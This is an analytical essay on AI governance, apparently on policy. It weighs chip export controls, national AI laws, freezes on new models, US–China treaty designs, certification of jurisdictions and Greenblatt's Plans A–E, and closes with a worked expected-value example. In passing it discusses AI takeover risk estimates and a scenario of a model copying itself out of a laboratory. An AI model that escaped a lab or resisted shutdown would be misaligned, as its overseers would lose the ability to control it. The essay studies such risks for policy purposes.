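Still, Chinese companies' present lag behind American ones, about four to nine months, sets a rough upper limit on the delay the controls have caused. The delay could be longer only if China would otherwise have been ahead, which seems unlikely given the difference in investment. The controls have therefore probably delayed Chinese companies by months rather than years. If the controls were lifted, some of the delay would remain, because Chinese companies would need time to build data centres for any new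 chips. Finke puts the fastest planned build for a gigawatt-scale site at 12 months.

### Whether anyone spends the lead on caution

A lead improves safety only if an American company uses it to delay a model or to move people and computing power into safety work. If the company keeps working at full speed, it reaches the dangerous stage just as soon and has done no more safety research by then.

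OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's refusal to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public are some evidence of such decisions, since both companies gave something up. But Anthropic's research has sped up, and The News International describes a faster release schedule at Google. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, which would have given direct evidence of how the company uses its lead. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

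In September, Amodei called for slower frontier development and OpenAI agreed, according to ifeng's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026). Critics suspected that the leading companies wanted rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow. On 30 November, Amodei proposed that Congress freeze newly trained breakthrough models for 60 to 90 days, during which companies could not use them to develop successors.

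With a lead of four to nine months, the United States could go through one such freeze and still be ahead. But if there were a freeze for every generation of models, each one delayed American progress by the full two or three months, and China did not slow down, a seven-month lead would disappear after three or four generations. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using their previous models during the freeze.

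## How the instruments combine, and how much weight to give a treaty

Repeated freezes on new models would use up the American lead over China unless China slowed down too, so a strict American law would work better alongside an international agreement. The agreement would also depend on national laws, because each government would have to make its own companies comply. A treaty's value therefore depends partly on what it adds to the other instruments, and on whether working towards it helps or hinders them.

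### Where the instruments need each other

Suppose the United States and China agreed on a compute cap. Each would need a law that lets officials enter data centres, read records and punish companies. They would also need a common standard for counting calculations. Otherwise one country might include the calculations used to generate practice answers during reinforcement learning while the other left them out, and the same training run could be legal in only one of them.

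Chip controls could help enforce the cap. Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, would put the supply of new chips under joint control and locate all existing ones. Export-control officials already do part of this work when they license sales and trace smuggled chips. But current American controls aim to keep chips away from China, and controls under a treaty would also have to keep them away from any American company that refused inspection.

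If the agreement spread to more countries, their laws would also have to be compatible. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that almost all of the twenty address the same four functions in similar terms. But of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, 15 decide which models to cover by matching a written description or naming the kind of content a model produces. These definitions are harder to align than compute thresholds, where countries can simply agree on a number, and courts in different countries may read even identical words differently. A quarter of the rules cover a single sector, such as finance or online safety, so a country can have many AI rules but no office that could carry out a treaty on frontier models.

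### Where they get in each other's way

Export controls can spoil talks, as they did in Geneva in 2024. They also give the United States something to trade, though Singer and McGuire both advise against relaxing them in exchange for safety promises. China could easily withdraw a promise after the chips were delivered, and the United States could not take them back. It would be safer to sell chips only to data centres that inspectors can monitor, and to stop sales if the inspections stop. China may not want chips on those terms, since it has restricted purchases of the H200 for fear of depending on American supply.

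Controls also affect the two governments' interest in a deal in opposite ways. The AI Futures Project thinks China might accept a deal because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie to defeat. The further behind the controls keep China, the stronger that motive becomes and the less reason the United States has to offer a tie.

A weak agreement might displace a strong one. Leaders can take credit for signing it, the public may stop worrying, and companies that have adapted to a mild rule will resist a stricter one. The 1963 nuclear test ban is a plausible example. It ended American, British and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, whose fallout had alarmed the public, but allowed underground tests, which continued for decades. A comprehensive ban opened for signature only in 1996 and has never entered into force.

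The first ozone treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, set no limits on any chemical, but the Montreal Protocol added them two years later, after scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Maas and Villalobos also point out that informal norms can fill a gap when negotiations on a binding regime stall.

A weak agreement does harm by displacing a stronger one only if the stronger one was achievable. The United States and China are not close to agreeing on a compute cap, so their incident channel and talks on testing probably do little harm of this kind. The danger would be greater after a serious accident, when leaders might be ready to accept inspections but could settle for a declaration instead.

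An agreement can also increase the danger if it collapses. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that Plan A pauses software progress from about 2030 but lets the world keep building data centres, so total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then broke down, the race would resume with up to 10,000 times as much hardware, and AI could improve itself far faster than it would have without a deal. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* rates breakdown as a bigger risk than secret projects.

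Plan A combines the treaty with a threat of sabotage. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo proposes that each country give its rival a kill switch for its new data centres, or build them in third countries where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. The United States might build in Mongolia, and China might build in Canada. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz quotes a critic who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting this, "no matter how good the economics are". Limiting chip production would be simpler, but it would reduce the economic gains that are supposed to keep both countries in the deal.

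### Certifying governments instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a scheme that uses national law, standards and trade controls together. A new International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions, not companies or models. The scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. A group of states agrees on minimum safety standards for frontier AI.
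2. Each state writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator licenses and inspects companies.
3. The organisation checks that each state has adopted the rules and is able to enforce them, and certifies the states that pass.
4. Certified states refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to sell them chips.
5. In a stricter version, a state has to put these trade restrictions into its own law before it can get a certificate.

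One possible set of standards would require licences for companies that train large models, for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and for training any model with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's draft prohibits training altogether at that level.

The fifth step deals with an old weakness of international agreements. Punishing a violator also burdens the countries that do it, so each member would rather leave it to the others. If the restrictions are already in every member's law, they apply by default, and a government has to act to avoid enforcing them. The restrictions also give outsiders a reason to join. In the earlier example of ten countries, the treaty stopped growing at two members unless outsiders faced a penalty of more than 2 units, and lost trade could be that penalty.

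The scheme borrows from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho and colleagues, 2023) singles out the international bodies in these three fields because they monitor whether governments adopt good rules and, in some cases, whether they enforce them. The Financial Action Task Force puts countries with weak controls on money laundering on a public "black" or "grey" list. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They also admit that trends in money laundering itself are hard to measure, so countries may have improved their laws without reducing the crime. The record in aviation is more encouraging. Air accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite an enormous increase in passengers, though better aircraft surely explain much of the fall.

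Certification has an advantage for rivals such as the United States and China, because each country's regulators would inspect its own companies and no foreign inspector would need to see a laboratory's code. Small countries without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. The standards could still reveal secrets, because setting a sensible compute threshold requires some knowledge of how efficient the best algorithms are. Trager and colleagues suggest private briefings to a few trusted officials, like those governments give the International Atomic Energy Agency, but expect states to withhold some information.

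States could also start without a treaty, as they did with the money-laundering task force. Trager, Kreps and Harack say in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players would be enough to begin. Without a treaty, the US would not need the approval of two-thirds of its Senate, although Congress might still have to pass the licensing rules.

In 2023, Trager and colleagues thought that the leading AI states would probably license frontier development in the coming years, but the United States has no such law. Under their proposal, the country with the most frontier developers would therefore fail certification, and certified states would have to ban its products, which few could do without. Import bans would also be hard to apply now that programmers everywhere use coding agents, because almost any product with software in it may contain code written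 by an uncertified model.

Trager and colleagues acknowledge that a key state's departure could set off a cascade of others. Their proposal also doesn't cover military AI, so certification would do little about a race between armed forces. Certification looks most useful for spreading an agreement that the United States and China have already accepted, or for holding together a group of countries with a large shared market.

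### Which instrument suits which risk

The most important time to prevent misuse of widely available models is just before a developer publishes the weights. A national law can require a test at that point and forbid publication if the model fails. But the best models with published weights are mostly Chinese and not far behind the leading models, so an American rule alone would delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only a few months, unless Chinese developers also held back.

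A narrow agreement on release would be worth seeking here. It would require much less of either government than a compute cap, and both say they want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Until one is reached, testing standards and domestic defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, deserve most of the effort. Export controls can only delay a capable foreign model.

Loss of control inside one company calls for national regulation first. If a model starts copying itself out of a laboratory, somebody has to enter the building, read the logs and shut down the machines within hours, and only the local government can order that. Under MIRI's draft, a state under suspicion has five days just to explain itself. National law also has to cover models in development, a gap in the EU's act that the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic exposed. An international agreement would add early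 warning from abroad and protect people from the next company in another country to reach the same point.

In a race between states, an agreement is the only instrument that restrains both sides with their consent. Export controls slow one side, and threats of sabotage may restrain both but could start a war. National law helps by making a government's offer to its rival more credible.

A treaty therefore deserves more weight from people who mainly fear an AI race than from those who mainly fear an accident at a leading American company in the next year or two.

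### How analysts rank the plans

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, orders five plans by how much political will they need:

- Plan A relies on strong international cooperation, which provides about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled advance.
- Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for safety.
- Plan C depends on the leading AI company, which spends its own lead of two to nine months on making its systems safe enough to take over the work.
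- In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power and little support from management.
- Plan E describes a company with almost no dedicated effort, where the main task is to create more political will.

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are personal judgements, but the gap suggests that cooperation would be very valuable. Greenblatt nevertheless concludes, after weighing how likely each situation is as well as how risky it is, that people should mostly work on Plans C and D, which depend on the staff and leaders of AI companies. Working on a plan that would remove most of the danger can still be a poor use of effort if the work hardly changes the plan's chance of happening.

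Greenblatt has since given the international route some support. In July 2026 Greenblatt called the AI Futures Project's Plan A unlikely but worth pushing for, because verification and transparency would help even if governments carried out only part of it. (The project uses the same letters for somewhat different plans. Its Plan B, for instance, includes sabotage of Chinese AI.)

Kokotajlo, who leads that project, now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Distillation provides some support for this, although nobody knows how large the effect would be. The first steps Kokotajlo suggests include tracking chips and requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for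 research.

This is a notable change of order for Kokotajlo, whose plan for a US–China deal is the best known, and it addresses a likely obstacle to such a deal. He explains in the same interview that when talks fail in the project's scenarios, it is because the United States won't let China verify American compliance. A government that already inspects its own companies would find it easier to show a rival the results.

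People who think alignment is very hard prioritize an international agreement. Barnett and Scher prefer a coordinated halt to the three other futures they consider. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, because people who rely on AI for alignment research would probably settle on wrong answers. But he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut frontier AI down, so it "doesn't look completely fatal".

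*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) compares three strategies, and its ranking of them depends on how hard alignment is and how much time remains. Under cooperative development, regulation at home and abroad gives careful developers an advantage. Under strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies effectively nationalises the laboratories and races ahead. The third strategy is a global moratorium.

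They favour cooperative development if there is plenty of time, and strategic advantage if alignment is fairly easy and powerful AI is less than five years away. They favour a moratorium if alignment is very hard and time is short, though they consider it the hardest of the three to bring about. Past treaties make this conclusion uncomfortable, because governments would most need a moratorium when they had the least time to negotiate one.

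Their most useful point is that starting with regulation keeps more options open than starting with a race. A government that regulates first can later tighten the rules into a moratorium or switch to racing. If it races first, its rivals will have less reason to trust it, so returning to cooperation will be much harder. This favours regulation as a first step even for someone unsure where it should lead.

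Sceptics of a treaty have different reasons. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds Plan A highly implausible, chiefly because he does not believe that superintelligence would be close to all-powerful. If he is right, there is much less for a treaty to prevent. McBride and Thierer expect authoritarian governments to cheat, so evidence that inspections work might change their minds, though it would not change Lee's. McGuire wants to put pressure on China first.

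Other papers don't favour a single approach. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) conclude that it is too early to say whether non-proliferation, a regime based on verification or an international monopoly would be most feasible, but that several policies would be useful under all three. CFG's *AI Preparedness*, a report on European policy, tests twenty options against five possible futures, from a plateau in AI progress to systems that automate their own improvement, and warns against betting heavily on any one future. Chip registers and government experts who can test models are good candidates for measures that would be useful in every case, because most of the instruments need them. The drawback of hedging is that a treaty may need a concentrated push from a head of government, which a little effort spread across every instrument will not provide.

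### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 10%, that an international agreement would halve it to 5%, and that a campaign raises the chance of an agreement from 5% to 7%. The campaign would then cut the overall risk by 0.1 percentage points, because it adds a 2% chance of a 5-point reduction.

For the same money and effort, another campaign could raise the chance of a national law from 40% to 60%. The law would cut the risk by only half a point, to 9.5%, but making it 20 points more likely would reduce the expected risk by 0.1 points, the same as the campaign for the agreement. The results are equal because the law is a tenth as effective as the agreement, but its campaign raises its chances ten times as much.

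The effect of one instrument on the other breaks the tie. If the campaign for the law also raises the chance of an agreement from 5% to 6%, it gains a further 0.05. That is a fairly strong assumption, because the campaign makes the law only 20 percentage points more likely. For the chance of an agreement to rise by one point, an agreement would have to be five points more likely with the law than without it, for example 8% instead of 3%.

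| Assumption | Risk cut by the treaty campaign (percentage points) | Risk cut by the law campaign (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The law does not affect the agreement | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The law campaign makes an agreement one point likelier | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| The law campaign makes an agreement one point less likely | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| An agreement becomes one point likelier, but the law cuts risk only to 9.8% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
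| An agreement becomes one point likelier, and the treaty campaign adds four points instead of two | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The ranking reverses if the law makes an agreement less likely, perhaps because voters think the problem is solved. It also reverses if the law does very little by itself, which could happen if most of the dangerous work moved abroad. Finally, it reverses if the treaty campaign can add more than three percentage points to the chance of an agreement, which might be possible after a frightening accident.

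Even if the agreement removed the entire 10% risk, the treaty campaign would only match the law campaign. Both would gain 0.2, because the one point the law campaign adds to the probability of an agreement would be worth twice as much. So when the law helps to bring about an agreement, even someone who thinks a treaty would solve the whole problem may have good reason to work on the law first.

The example also assumes that an agreement halves the risk on average, which depends on how long agreements last. Suppose an agreement that holds cuts the risk to 2%, while one that collapses leaves it at 12% because unused computing power has piled up. With a 70% chance of holding, the average is 5%, as assumed above. With a 50% chance, it is 7%, and the treaty campaign gains only 0.06 points instead of 0.1.
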